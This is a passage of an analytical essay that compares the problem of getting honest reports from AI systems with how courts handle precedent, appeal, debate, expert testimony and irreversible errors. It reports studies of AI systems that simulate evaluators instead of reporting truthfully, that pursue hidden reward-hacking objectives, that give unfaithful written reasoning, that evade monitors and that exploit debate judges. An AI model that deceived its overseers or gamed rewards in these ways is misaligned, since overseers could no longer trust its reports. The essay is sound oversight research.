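The first concerns an evaluator whose training mistakes the AI can learn to predict. Suppose the engineer labels 1,000 pieces of code and always overlooks one kind of bug, which occurs in 20 of them. An honest AI that spots every bug matches 980 labels, while an AI that predicts the engineer matches all 1,000. Every AI that earns the highest possible training reward is therefore dishonest and gives the evaluator's answers. Friedl and colleagues call such an AI an evaluation simulator, a more general name for the human simulator. If the engineer had made 20 mistakes at random, nobody could have predicted them, and the honest AI might still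 have done as well as any other.

The other theorem applies even if every label in training is correct. If the evaluator would make mistakes in some situation outside the training set, and the training method does not distinguish between AIs that do equally well in training, the method may produce the evaluation simulator. Despite the work's title, this proves only that such training cannot guarantee an honest reporter, which Christiano and colleagues had already argued informally.

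The theorem also depends heavily on the assumption that a training method doesn't favour either of two reporters that score equally well. Given that assumption, it is not very surprising that training might produce either one. Real training methods do favour some solutions, such as simpler ones, though the Game of Life example shows that simplicity can favour the wrong reporter. Developers can also examine more than the answers. Friedl and colleagues suggest that interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, could provide feedback, and their theorem doesn't rule out such methods.

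Other assumptions make the reporter's task easier than in practice. The AI and its developers use the same set of variables, each question refers unambiguously to one of them, and the AI is never mistaken about what it observes. These assumptions leave out ontology mismatch, as Friedl and colleagues acknowledge. So the risk of getting a human simulator would remain even if somebody solved the translation problem. Friedl and colleagues also ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that corresponds to nothing in the AI's model of the world. I think no answer could be honest by their definition, because the AI would have no most probable value to give.

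### Precedents for Reddit comments

Experiments on present AI systems have mostly used situations that people understand well, such as rude comments, a criminal appeal and requests for medical advice. They test whether a system can extend human judgments in familiar situations where nobody has tampered with the information people rely on.

The most direct test of precedent is by Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Case Law Grounding*. They compared decisions based on written guidelines with decisions based on past cases. Some of the decisions were about whether to keep or remove comments in three communities on the discussion site Reddit. Others were ratings of how toxic a social media post was, on a scale from 1 to 5, as judged by two groups of people with different experience of such posts. The precedent method worked as follows:

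1. Software retrieved the 15 past cases whose text was closest in meaning to the new one.
2. A person or a language model marked each of them as a precedent or as not applicable.
3. The decisions in the selected precedents determined the new decision.

For example, if a comment invited people to a chat server about a game, the method would look up how moderators had handled similar invitations. Chen and Zhang recruited 35 people from the Reddit communities and 60 from a survey platform, and ran the same comparison with off-the-shelf language models. The table shows the gain in accuracy over written guidelines, in percentage points.

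| Group whose decisions were the target | Gain for people | Gain for language models |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity: had seen toxic posts, never a target | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| Toxicity: had seen toxic posts and been a target | 19.1 | 20.8 |
| Reddit: Coronavirus | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| Reddit: Games | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| Reddit: AmItheAsshole | 3.3 (not significant) | 10.6 (not significant) |

These are large gains, though the samples were small. With five comparisons, a cautious statistician might require a significance level of 0.05/5 = 0.01 in each. Three of the language models' results meet that standard, but at most one of the human results does. Chen and Zhang suspect that AmItheAsshole, where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, was different because its moderators tolerate a lot of ambiguous material.

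The gains also depended on making the precedents binding. After looking through the past cases, the human participants gave a second decision in which they were free to depart from them. In the four groups where binding precedents had helped, these free decisions were not significantly more accurate than decisions based on guidelines. In AmItheAsshole, by contrast, the free decisions were 20 points more accurate. So in most groups, showing people good examples wasn't enough, and they did better when they had to follow the cases they had themselves picked out as similar. Binding judges to decisions they might not have made is meant to have roughly the same effect.

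"Accuracy" here means agreement with what the group had decided. A method that only predicted the moderators' decisions would get a perfect score, so the experiment doesn't show whether a method has learned the community's standard or just learned to predict its moderators. For Reddit comments the difference may not matter much, because a community's standard consists largely of what its members and moderators accept. The result is good evidence that precedents help a language model with questions of that kind, but much weaker evidence about questions where the moderators could all be wrong.

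### Sympathy for the defendant

In one simulated war crimes appeal, following precedent and predicting judges lead to different answers. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o this appeal, which an earlier experiment had given to 31 US federal judges. The experiment independently varied whether the description made the defendant sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. This produced four versions of the case, with about eight judges per version.

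Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. Law students in the earlier experiment had shown the same pattern, while the federal judges had responded to sympathy rather than precedent. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make the model decide more like the judges, but none worked. They concluded that the model was a formalist, meaning a judge who applies the rules strictly.

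Whether GPT-4o succeeded depends on what we wanted to teach it. On Holmes's view, the law is what those judges would do, so GPT-4o got it wrong. On Hart's view, the judges may have been wrong, since a scorer who feels sorry for one side is still supposed to apply the scoring rule. Training a model on the judges' decisions in this experiment would have taught it to favour likeable defendants.

Posner described another experiment in an April 2026 lecture, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. Human judges and AI models had to decide which jurisdiction's law should apply to a dispute. The judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made factual or legal errors, while the models applied the governing rules consistently and without a mistake. Posner did not take this as a reason to replace the judges, pointing out that law students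 also apply rules rigidly and asking whether anyone would want them as judges.

His explanation, which bears on training from precedent more generally, was that AI models learn from published opinions. These contain the official reasons for decisions but not the motives and institutional pressures that also shaped them. If he is right, a model trained on case law learns from a systematically incomplete record. This might be an advantage where what's missing is bias, but it is a handicap where what's missing is the practical judgment experienced judges use to recognize when a rule has stopped serving its purpose.

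Neither experiment tells us much about hard cases, because in both the law apparently pointed to an answer and the test was whether the decision-maker would follow it. Models have seemed less consistent when the dispute was over what ordinary words mean. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) argues against using language models for this purpose. It reports that changing a question's format could lead a model to a wildly different conclusion, and that the models' judgments correlated only weakly to moderately with people's. At least one US federal appeals judge has consulted a model on whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, though the point didn't decide the case. A judge who gets a clear answer to such a question should probably ask it again in a different form.

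### When the principles run out

Developers mostly teach language models with judgments much smaller than court rulings. An annotator, either a person or another model, sees two possible answers to a user's request and picks the better one. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) compares the annotator's freedom in making this choice to a judge's discretion.

Annotators need discretion when their principles conflict, or when none favours one answer over another. Suppose a user feels tired and cannot concentrate. One answer tells her to see a doctor, another lists depression, diabetes and a brain tumour as possible causes, and a third tells her to relax and rest. An annotator's choice will depend on whether they care most about accuracy, referring people to experts, or reducing anxiety. Three principles can be ranked in 3! = 6 ways, and ten in 10! = 3,628,800. The annotator's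 click records which answer they preferred, but not how they ranked the principles.

The usual next step is to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score *r* and uses the scores to predict the annotators' choices. The standard formula for the probability that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B))).

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted probability that an annotator prefers A is 1/(1 + e^(−1)) ≈ 0.73. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that score well. The reward model is designed to predict annotators' judgments, so it can learn any consistent pattern in them, including systematic mistakes.

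Buyl and colleagues measured how annotators used their discretion in two public collections of such choices about safety, and concluded that they had far too much discretion and often used it arbitrarily. Reward models trained on the choices could closely reproduce the annotators' priorities, but language models trained with those reward models did not necessarily do so. Three widely used models, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also ranked principles significantly differently from the human annotators. So even when one system learns to predict past rulings well, a second system trained on its predictions may decide cases by different priorities.

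Some developers also publish a specification, a document that sets out how a model should behave. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) looks for gaps in these documents. The researchers generated more than 300,000 scenarios in which a model had to put one value ahead of another, and collected responses from twelve leading models. They found principles that contradicted each other, principles too coarse to separate better responses from worse ones, and wording that models interpreted in different ways. Violations of the specification were 5 to 13 times as common where the models disagreed most. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which reviews this work, notes that the problems appeared even among models trained on the same specification.

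Disagreement alone would explain part of the higher rate of violations. If a specification requires one response and two models respond in opposite ways, at least one of them must violate it. If the specification leaves a question open, neither response is a violation, so a count of violations will miss some of the hardest cases. Still, comparing models' responses seems to be an easy way to find where written principles need a ruling, and the researchers suggest that developers use disagreements to decide what to clarify.

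Agreement is harder to interpret. Twelve models that had all learned to answer from the camera footage would agree that the diamond was on its pedestal if the footage showed it there, even if it was gone. A search for disagreement would miss that case.

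## What does appeal do for courts, and can an AI have it?

Asking the same judge twelve times would not help a court much either. If the scooter rider thinks the judge got it wrong, she can appeal, and different judges will review the decision.

The rider's appeal can do three things. The higher court may correct an error by finding that the judge misread the rule and cancelling the fine. Its decision also binds the judges below it, so legal doctrine converges and parks under the same rule don't end up with different laws about scooters. And even if the rider loses again, someone other than the first judge has had to consider her objection, which makes the courts accountable to the losing party.

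An AI could have a substitute for one of these functions without the others. For example, a second model that rechecks every answer might correct errors, but it gives the people affected by an answer no way to object.

### How often appeals succeed

According to the U.S. Courts, the federal courts of appeals reversed the lower decision in 7.9% of the appeals they decided on the merits in the year to 30 September 2025. The figures exclude the specialized Federal Circuit. The rate was 11.5% for most private civil cases and 7.5% for criminal cases. The criminal rate would be about 5.4% without the District of Columbia, where the court reversed in an unusually high 153 of 176 cases.

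The 92% figure does not measure how often trial judges are right. Many losing parties never appeal, and appeal judges often defer to the trial judge, which lets some doubtful decisions stand. The tables also count a decision as affirmed if the court affirmed one part and reversed another.

Appeals are slow. The U.S. Courts report that in the same year, the median time to a final decision was 9.9 months from the notice of appeal and 33.9 months from the start of the case in the lower court. For the year to 30 June 2026, the U.S. Courts' *U.S. Court of Appeals Summary* gives medians that range from 5.8 months in the Eighth Circuit to 15.9 in the Second.

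Appeals also don't bring courts into full agreement. The Supreme Court decided only 68 argued cases in each of its 2023 and 2024 terms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Court of Appeals* (2026), so the courts of appeals often have the last word. They sometimes disagree about the same federal law. The Service's *Congressional Court Watcher* (2026) notes that the law then treats people in similar situations differently depending on where they are.

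### How biased judges can improve the law

*The Evolution of Common Law* (Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2007) presents a model in which differences between appeal judges with strong political views can improve the law as well as make it worse. These judges cannot simply discard a precedent they dislike, but with some effort they can distinguish it, which means holding that it doesn't apply to the new case because of a fact the earlier court did not consider.

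A dog-bite case with invented numbers shows how this works. The dog's aggressiveness *a* and the crowdedness of the place *u* each range from 0 to 1, and every combination is equally common. In this example, the best rule makes the owner pay whenever *a* + *u* is at least 1, so the owner of a fairly calm dog pays only if he took it somewhere crowded.

1. The first judge considers only aggressiveness. She sympathizes with victims and makes the owner pay whenever *a* is at least 0.3. This gives the wrong result in 29% of cases, mostly because owners pay for bites in quiet places.
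2. A later judge sympathizes with owners. He has to respect the precedent, but he can add a distinction. He holds that the owner of an aggressive dog pays only if *u* is at least 0.5.
3. His threshold is too high, since an unbiased judge would have chosen 0.35. But the law now takes crowdedness into account, and the share of wrong results falls from 29% to 19%.

The second judge wanted to help owners and made the law more precise in the process. Gennaioli and Shleifer call their main result the Cardozo theorem, after the American judge Benjamin Cardozo. It holds that legal evolution is beneficial on average even when judges pursue their own agendas, because opposing biases tend to cancel out while the distinctions the judges add remain.

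The result holds only on average, and a particular distinction can increase the share of wrong results. Suppose the later judge also favours victims. He leaves the rule for aggressive dogs alone and makes the owners of calm dogs pay too if *u* is at least 0.6. The share of wrong results then rises from 29% to 32%. The process also stalls if distinguishing a precedent takes judges too much effort, and if they could overrule precedents freely, the law might keep reversing as new judges joined the court. A court can also distinguish a case only by a fact it knows about, so if nobody had recorded how crowded the place was, no judge could have made the better distinction.

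Several AI models could do something similar with a written specification, each pointing out distinctions the others missed. This would work best if they had different biases.

### Do three models count as three judges?

US appeals usually go to a panel of three judges, who decide by majority. If each judge is right with probability *p* and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

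*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*).

The first term is the chance that all three judges are right, and the second is the chance that exactly two are. For *p* = 0.8 this gives 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896, so if each judge is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If the judges always make the same mistakes, the majority is right 80% of the time, the same as one judge alone.

A majority of fifteen independent judges of this quality would be right 99.6% of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of fifteen models answered only 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer. But when models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so the majority vote often produced a shared mistake.

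*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest measurements of how often models make the same mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions, answered by 71 models, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On another set, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Mistakes were more alike among models from the same company. They were also more alike among more accurate models, even when those models came from different companies and had different designs.

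Like Kim and colleagues, Goel and colleagues found in 2025 that more capable models make more similar mistakes. They used a different measure of similarity, which accounts for the probability each model assigned to each answer. They also found that models acting as judges favour models similar to themselves.

The 60% figure needs careful interpretation because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people would also choose them more often than chance. The figure also covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't measure how often one model would have caught the other's mistake. On a yes-or-no question, such as whether the diamond is in the vault, two wrong answers are always the same, so the relevant measure is how often both models are wrong at once.

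*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, while the usual range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. The comparison may exaggerate the difference, because the human range comes from earlier research rather than the same questions, and a surprising event makes everybody's forecast wrong in the same direction. Still, the evidence suggests that asking a second model gives much less protection than asking a second judge, and that the protection may shrink as models improve.

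Kim and colleagues also tested using one model's answers as the key for grading other models. The grader overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself because it counted shared mistakes as correct. It underestimated stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own answers were mistaken. An appeal court staffed by weaker models could therefore reverse a superhuman system's decisions in cases where only that system was right.

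### The same record

Even fully independent reviewers can fail if they all lack the same fact. Appeal judges normally work from the trial record, which contains the evidence the trial judge had. They may not have seen a witness testify, but they can read every word she said. The two courts that disagreed about Burr's chicken coop, for example, had the same facts.

The people who review a reporter's answer about the diamond have only the footage to go on. Suppose three reviewers each judge correctly what the footage shows 99% of the time, with independent errors. By the formula, their majority will be right about what it shows 99.97% of the time. But if someone has tampered with the footage flawlessly, the reviewers will almost certainly all agree that the diamond is safe, and adding more reviewers would only make that wrong answer look more certain. A human court of appeal would make the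 same mistake as the human simulator.

Appeal should therefore work better for rulings than for reports. Once the owner knows that the diamond is in a crack in the outer wall, a panel of people can debate whether the crack belongs to the vault, and a second panel can correct the first. But somebody has to tell the panels about the crack, and it remains an open question whether methods other than appeal can get that fact into the record.

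### Let two models argue

In debate, a method Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. Each debater is meant to expose what the other has left out, much as opposing lawyers do.

The latest experiment with human judges is by Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Participants first chose the statement they believed. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each defending one statement, and chose again. Roughly half the participants started with a false belief about the general topic.

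Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. It did not improve in a comparison group, where a single AI adviser argued for one statement, which was false half the time. Combining several people's decisions after the debate, with more weight given to confident ones, produced the best result, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

This is encouraging evidence that people can learn something from a debate they are not qualified to take part in. But more than two fifths of individual judges still chose the false statement, compared with the half expected from guessing. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall was not statistically significant.

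Carro and colleagues also let panels of AI judges discuss the case after the debate. In panels of seven made up of different models, accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. Panels of identical models became slightly less accurate, if anything. In these panels, minority judges with the right answer abandoned it more often than minority judges with the wrong answer corrected theirs. These results fit Gennaioli and Shleifer's point about the value of diverse judges, though a three-round discussion is very different from the evolution of the common law.

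Debate seems most useful when the debaters know something the judge doesn't. Carro and colleagues review experiments in which debaters could read a story that the judge could not see, and debate did better than a single adviser. When debaters had no such advantage, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Debate may also help with the vault, where the predictor has information the owner lacks, but the story experiments let debaters quote the text, and the judge could trust the quotations. If a debater claimed that the predictor places glass at (5, 5, 1), the owner would have no comparable way to confirm it, especially if the predictor's ontology contains neither glass nor positions.

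*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) treats the person as someone who checks an AI's claims. Its guarantees depend on how often a check lets a false claim through and how often the person carries out the check wrongly. If a false claim has a 0.3 probability of passing each of five independent checks, it has a probability of 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%, of passing all five. But if every check relies on the same hijacked camera, the claim passes each time, so repeating the check doesn't help.

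It is also uncertain whether debate will keep working as AI systems improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a study of four oversight methods. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but every method did worse as the overseen system grew stronger. Training on debates may help. Carro and colleagues cite a first result in which it made models less likely to exploit flaws in their reward, but also another experiment in which trained debaters learned to exploit the judge.

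### Treat the AI as an expert witness

Courts already deal with witnesses who know more than the judge. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), two families claimed that a drug for morning sickness had caused their children's birth defects. The US Supreme Court held that a trial judge must decide whether an expert's method is reliable before a jury may hear the conclusion. The judge can ask whether anyone has tested the method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it is wrong, whether standards control its use, and whether experts in the field generally accept it.

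This is closer to the owner's position than ordinary appeal, because the judge doesn't need to check the conclusion herself. She can't tell whether the drug causes birth defects, but she can ask how well the expert's method has performed in cases where someone could check the answer. In August 2025 the US federal judiciary invited comments on a proposed rule of evidence that would apply similar tests to some machine-generated evidence presented without an expert witness.

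For a reporter, the question about error rates is the most useful and also the hardest to answer. Developers can measure errors only in cases people can check, so a low measured rate guarantees little about flawless tampering. A new clinical trial can, at least in principle, show whether a drug expert was right, but the owner may never find out whether the AI was.

Review by other experts doesn't fill the gap either, unless somebody else has the necessary expertise. In a court, the other side can usually hire its own toxicologist, who has similar training and can explain where the first one went wrong. In the worst case for ELK, the only other experts are similar AI systems, which may share the first system's mistakes. A Daubert-style test would still help keep out reporters that fail on the cases people can check.

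### Look inside

Developers can also examine the internal activity that produced an AI's answer, which no court can do with a witness. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit known flaws in the reward models that score AI answers. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model. The three teams that found it had access to the model's internals and training data, while the team that failed could only question the model.

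This was a real test, since the investigators didn't know what they were looking for. But people could easily understand the objective once they found it, and the training data helped the successful teams a lot. Finding a human-readable description of a hidden goal is easier than finding a thief in a representation that contains no people.

A common way to inspect a model is to train a probe, a small classifier that reads a property such as "the diamond is in the vault" from the model's internal activity. Somebody has to supply labelled examples to train it. A probe is a small reporter, so if its labels come only from cases that people can check, it may become another human simulator. Methods that look for structure without labels avoid this problem at first, but a person still has to decide what the structure means.

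### Hold the trial again

Developers can also review an AI's decisions in a way that is impossible with human judges, who would remember the earlier hearing. They can restore a model to an earlier state and give it the same case a thousand times, changing only the defendant's likeability or the order of the arguments. Posner and Saran did a small version of this when they varied the precedent and how sympathetic the defendant was in the war crimes appeal they gave GPT-4o.

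For the vault, the ideal experiment would have two parts:

1. Keep the diamond where it is and change only what the camera shows.
2. Keep the footage the same and move the diamond.

The direct translator's answer should change only in the second part, and the human simulator's only in the first. Two tests that take little effort would then distinguish reporters that the original training could not.

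These changes are hard to make. Developers can stage both parts with tampering they understand, but the human simulator might pass those tests if a viewer could detect the tampering. To test a case of flawless tampering, developers would have to edit the predictor's state directly so that the diamond moved but the footage stayed the same. That requires knowing how the predictor represents the diamond, which is most of the problem they were trying to solve. A capable system may also behave differently when it recognizes a test, and Kolt and colleagues list evidence that current models sometimes recognize safety tests.

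Still, varied questions can expose a bad answer even when nobody knows the right one. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues asked models whether one thing was larger or later than another, then reversed the question. Sometimes a model answered yes both times and wrote a plausible argument for each answer. They found this inconsistency in 13% of cases for GPT-4o-mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned before answering. A consistent reporter may still be wrong, as the human simulator would be.

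### Who gets to be heard?

These substitutes mostly aim to correct errors, and they do little for the losing party. In *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (1978), Fuller argued that what distinguishes adjudication is the way people take part in it. People take part in elections by voting, in contracts by negotiating, and in court cases by presenting evidence and reasoned arguments for a decision in their favour. On this view, a judge who reached the right result without listening to a party would have failed at part of the job.

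Courts give people less of a hearing than this ideal suggests. The U.S. Courts report that the courts of appeals heard oral argument in 23.8% of the appeals they decided on the merits in the year to September 2025, and decided the rest on written briefs. But a party can also present reasons in a written brief, and can expect somebody with the power to change the result to read it.

An AI could easily read everyone's arguments. It could hear from every park user about scooters, in any language, for less money than a court would need. It is less clear whether it would respond to them in the right way. If a user pressures a model into changing a correct answer, she has influenced the decision, but we wouldn't call that a fair hearing. Many people affected by an answer may also never learn that anyone asked the question.

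Fuller thought that some problems are unsuitable for courts because every part of the problem affects the others. He called these problems polycentric and compared them to a spider's web, in which a pull on one strand changes the tension in all the others. In one of his examples, a woman left her paintings to two museums "in equal shares". Whether one museum should get a particular Renoir depends on who gets the Cézanne and every other painting in the collection. The museums could argue about a single painting but could not sensibly argue about every possible division. Fuller added that most disputes have some polycentric elements, so a dispute's suitability for courts is a matter of degree.

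Whether a scooter is a vehicle looks like a manageable question for a court, but it can become polycentric when developers answer it by training a model. Training that corrects the model's answer about scooters may also change its answers about wheelchairs and delivery robots, and perhaps about what counts as "dangerous" in an unrelated rule. The scooter rider can argue her own case, but nobody can tell her in advance what else would change if she won. Developers can reduce this problem by storing rulings in a separate document for the model to consult, since an edit there is at least visible.

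Someone must also have the authority to decide. The rider may think the court is wrong, but she can accept that her community gave it this power and that the power has limits. Kolt and colleagues point out that the principles companies write for their own models mostly lack this public legitimacy. An appeal from one model to another at the same company would not change who has the authority. A panel of people from outside the company with the power to overturn answers might, if they could understand the cases.

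### Do stated reasons bind an AI?

Legitimacy also depends on giving reasons. Suppose the judge writes that the scooter is a vehicle because it is fast enough to hurt someone. Next month, the rider of a slow scooter can quote that sentence, and the judge will have to let him in or explain what is different.

According to the U.S. Courts, 85.9% of appeal decisions on the merits in the year to September 2025 were unpublished, and unpublished decisions generally don't bind later panels. About 95% of all the decisions, published or not, gave reasons. So most losing parties learn why they lost, but only a minority of cases produce reasons that other people can hold the court to.

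A published reason can bind a judge even if it was not her real motive. Perhaps a scooter annoyed her that morning and she thought of the argument about speed afterwards, but the next rider can still rely on that argument. Developers could give an AI's reasons the same force by saving them, applying them to new cases and rejecting answers that conflict with them. A current model will not necessarily do this by itself, because it may answer the next user without any record of the reasons it gave the last one.

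That would be reasonable for rulings, where the reason is a commitment about future cases. For reports, the owner needs to know what produced the answer, and there is evidence that a model's written reasoning often leaves this out. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A. In cases where the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time.

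Newer models may do better. The hints were also easy to use without written reasoning. *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons et al., 2025) found that models had much more trouble hiding what they were doing when a task was too hard to complete without writing out the steps. Written reasoning can therefore be good evidence when the system needs it to get the answer. But the SmartVault's predictor works out where the diamond is before anyone asks the reporter a question, so the reporter could write its explanation afterwards.

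## What changes when new cases come fast, do lasting harm or are made on purpose?

Appeals and written reasons take time, which courts usually have. Courts get their hard cases one by one and can often compensate the loser if a ruling turns out to be wrong. Most of the people involved didn't set out to create a difficult case. An AI system may have none of these advantages. The law can need a lot of time even for a word that most people would have thought was settled.

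### Twelve years to redefine death

For most of history, nobody had to choose between the heart and the brain as the test of death, because a brain without blood dies, and without the brain, breathing and circulation stop. Once mechanical ventilators could take over breathing, doctors began to see patients whose hearts were beating but who would never regain consciousness or breathe on their own. The regularity behind the word "death" had failed in real patients, whereas Waismann had to invent his example, a cat that came back to life.

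*Defining Death Anew* (Clinton, 2025) describes how a Harvard committee argued in 1968 that doctors should treat irreversible coma as death. The committee listed signs of it, such as a flat brain-wave recording and no unassisted breathing. Its main reasons were practical, including the burden on patients and families and the cost of care. Doctors had no generally accepted way to take a living comatose patient off a ventilator. Surgeons could also transplant organs in better condition if the donor was legally dead while the heart was still beating.

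Some surgeons did not wait for the law to settle when a patient is dead. In May 1968 a team in Virginia removed the heart and kidneys of Bruce Tucker about twenty hours after he arrived at the hospital. His family had not consented, and they sued for wrongful death. The doctors won in 1972, on the ground that the state of Tucker's brain meant he was already dead. According to Clinton, this was the first US ruling to accept loss of brain function as death. It came four years after the operation, which no verdict could have undone.

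Meanwhile, legislatures were trying different definitions of death. In 1970 Kansas passed the first statute, which gave two definitions, one based on circulation and the other on the brain. Critics said this made it look as if there were two kinds of death, one of them for organ donors. In 1972 Alexander Capron and Leon Kass proposed using the brain test only when artificial support made the traditional test unusable. The American Bar Association's 1975 model definition dropped the traditional test, although doctors used it for the vast majority of deaths. Because states used different definitions, a patient could be legally dead in one state while an identical patient was legally alive in another.

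The Uniform Determination of Death Act, a model statute published in August 1980, replaced most of this patchwork. A presidential commission set out the case for it in 1981. Under the act, a person is dead once they have irreversibly lost either circulation and breathing or "all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem". The drafters deliberately did not say how the two tests relate, because they wanted a text that most people could accept. The approach worked, and the act is now law in 37 states by Clinton's count.

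The agreement has since weakened. The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model statutes for the states, began a revision in 2020 and paused it indefinitely in 2023. Thumma, Weeks and Farahany, who led the drafting committee, wrote in *By Statute or by Common Law?* (2024) that the work was still on hold. One problem is that doctors cannot reliably test every function of the brain. *Addressing the Problem of Brain Death Misdiagnosis* describes a proposal to let doctors declare death even if the brain still regulates some hormones, which neurologists' guidelines already allow. Families also object more often. In New Jersey, people with a religious objection can require doctors to determine death by the heart and lungs instead, according to *An Investigation into the Public's Attitude Toward Opting out of Brain Death*.

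In 2026 a Texas family asked a court to stop a hospital from testing whether their two-year-old daughter, who had nearly drowned, was brain-dead. A law professor quoted in WTOP News' *A Houston drowning tests whether Texas law gives the right to deny* (2026) said that no Texas court appeared to have ruled on whether such tests are legal, 58 years after the Harvard report.

### A hundred hard cases a day

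Suppose an AI system makes a million decisions a day about how to apply words like "safe" or "private", and one in ten thousand is a hard case. It would face 100 hard cases a day, more than the 68 argued cases the US Supreme Court decided in each of two recent terms. In the twelve years between the Harvard report and the model act, it would face about 438,000. If it settled on a bad reading of a word and people took a month to notice, it could have applied that reading in up to 3,000 hard cases.

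Speed also has advantages. Developers can update every copy of a model at once, whereas each state had to pass its own statute on death. But the slow legal process gave people time to compare alternatives. Some philosophers wanted to count permanent loss of consciousness as death even if the patient could still breathe. Others required physical destruction of the whole brain. People could see what each proposal implied, and different states tried different statutes. A single AI system would apply one answer everywhere from the first day, so people would have less to compare it with.

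Capron and Kass also suggested a way to save time. They distinguished between the concept of death, general standards for it, operational criteria, and specific tests. They thought legislatures should fix only the general standards, so that doctors could improve the tests without a new law. The vault's owner could similarly rule that the outer wall counts as part of the vault and let the AI apply the ruling to thousands of cracks.

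A test has to measure what the standard covers. The legal definition of death covers all functions of the brain, but medical tests check only some of them. Doctors could discover this gap because they understand both the definition and the tests. If an AI designs its own test using concepts unfamiliar to people, they may be unable to compare the test with the standard.

### One error in a million

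A wrong fine can be repaid, but Tucker's surgeons could not have returned his heart. When errors are irreversible, an error rate that sounds excellent may be far too high. Suppose a system makes one irreversible error per million rulings on average, and its errors are independent. The chance that it makes none in ten million rulings is

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^10,000,000 ≈ e^(−10) ≈ 0.000045,

or about 0.005%. On average it would make ten such errors. For a 99% chance of making none, the error rate would have to be about one per billion.

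Testing could hardly establish that the error rate is below one per billion. To be 95% confident of that, developers would need about three billion independent test cases without an error, and somebody would have to know the right answer to each. The test cases would also have to resemble those the system will face later.

Independence is a strong assumption, because one misunderstanding can affect many similar cases. Suppose that errors come in batches of 1,000, at the same average rate. Ten million rulings would then contain 0.01 batches on average, so the chance of no errors rises to about 99%. But if a batch occurs, it causes a thousand irreversible harms, perhaps before anyone notices the first. A long clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it would be if errors were independent.

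### Asking a mentor

An obvious remedy is to ask a person before acting in an unfamiliar case. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies when this can work. In its model, an AI agent faces a sequence of *T* situations. In each, it either acts on its own or asks a mentor, who shows what he would do. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, meaning irreparable harm. Multiplying these probabilities gives the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe in all *T* situations.

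The agent never observes the probabilities, so it can learn only from the mentor. Its regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus its own. Plaut and colleagues want the total regret to approach zero as *T* grows, while the agent asks the mentor in a shrinking share of situations.

They assume what they call local generalization, which means that advice for one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. If *x* is the present situation and *x′* an earlier one, using the mentor's action from *x′* changes the probability of avoiding catastrophe by at most

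*L* × (distance between *x* and *x′*),

where *L* is a fixed number. A judge makes a similar assumption when she follows a precedent in a case that closely resembles it.

This assumption is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that in the worst case, an agent that asks its mentor about a vanishing share of situations is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. In their construction, situations fall into many small sections, and knowing the right action in one section doesn't help the agent find the right action in another.

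Suppose, using invented numbers, that a million situations are spread evenly over 10,000 sections and the agent asks about 1,000 of these situations. The agent then has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, because it has asked no question there. With *L* = 1, a wrong guess adds only 0.000025 on average to the risk of catastrophe. But the agent will guess wrong about 450,000 times, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is roughly e^(−11.25), or about 1 in 77,000.

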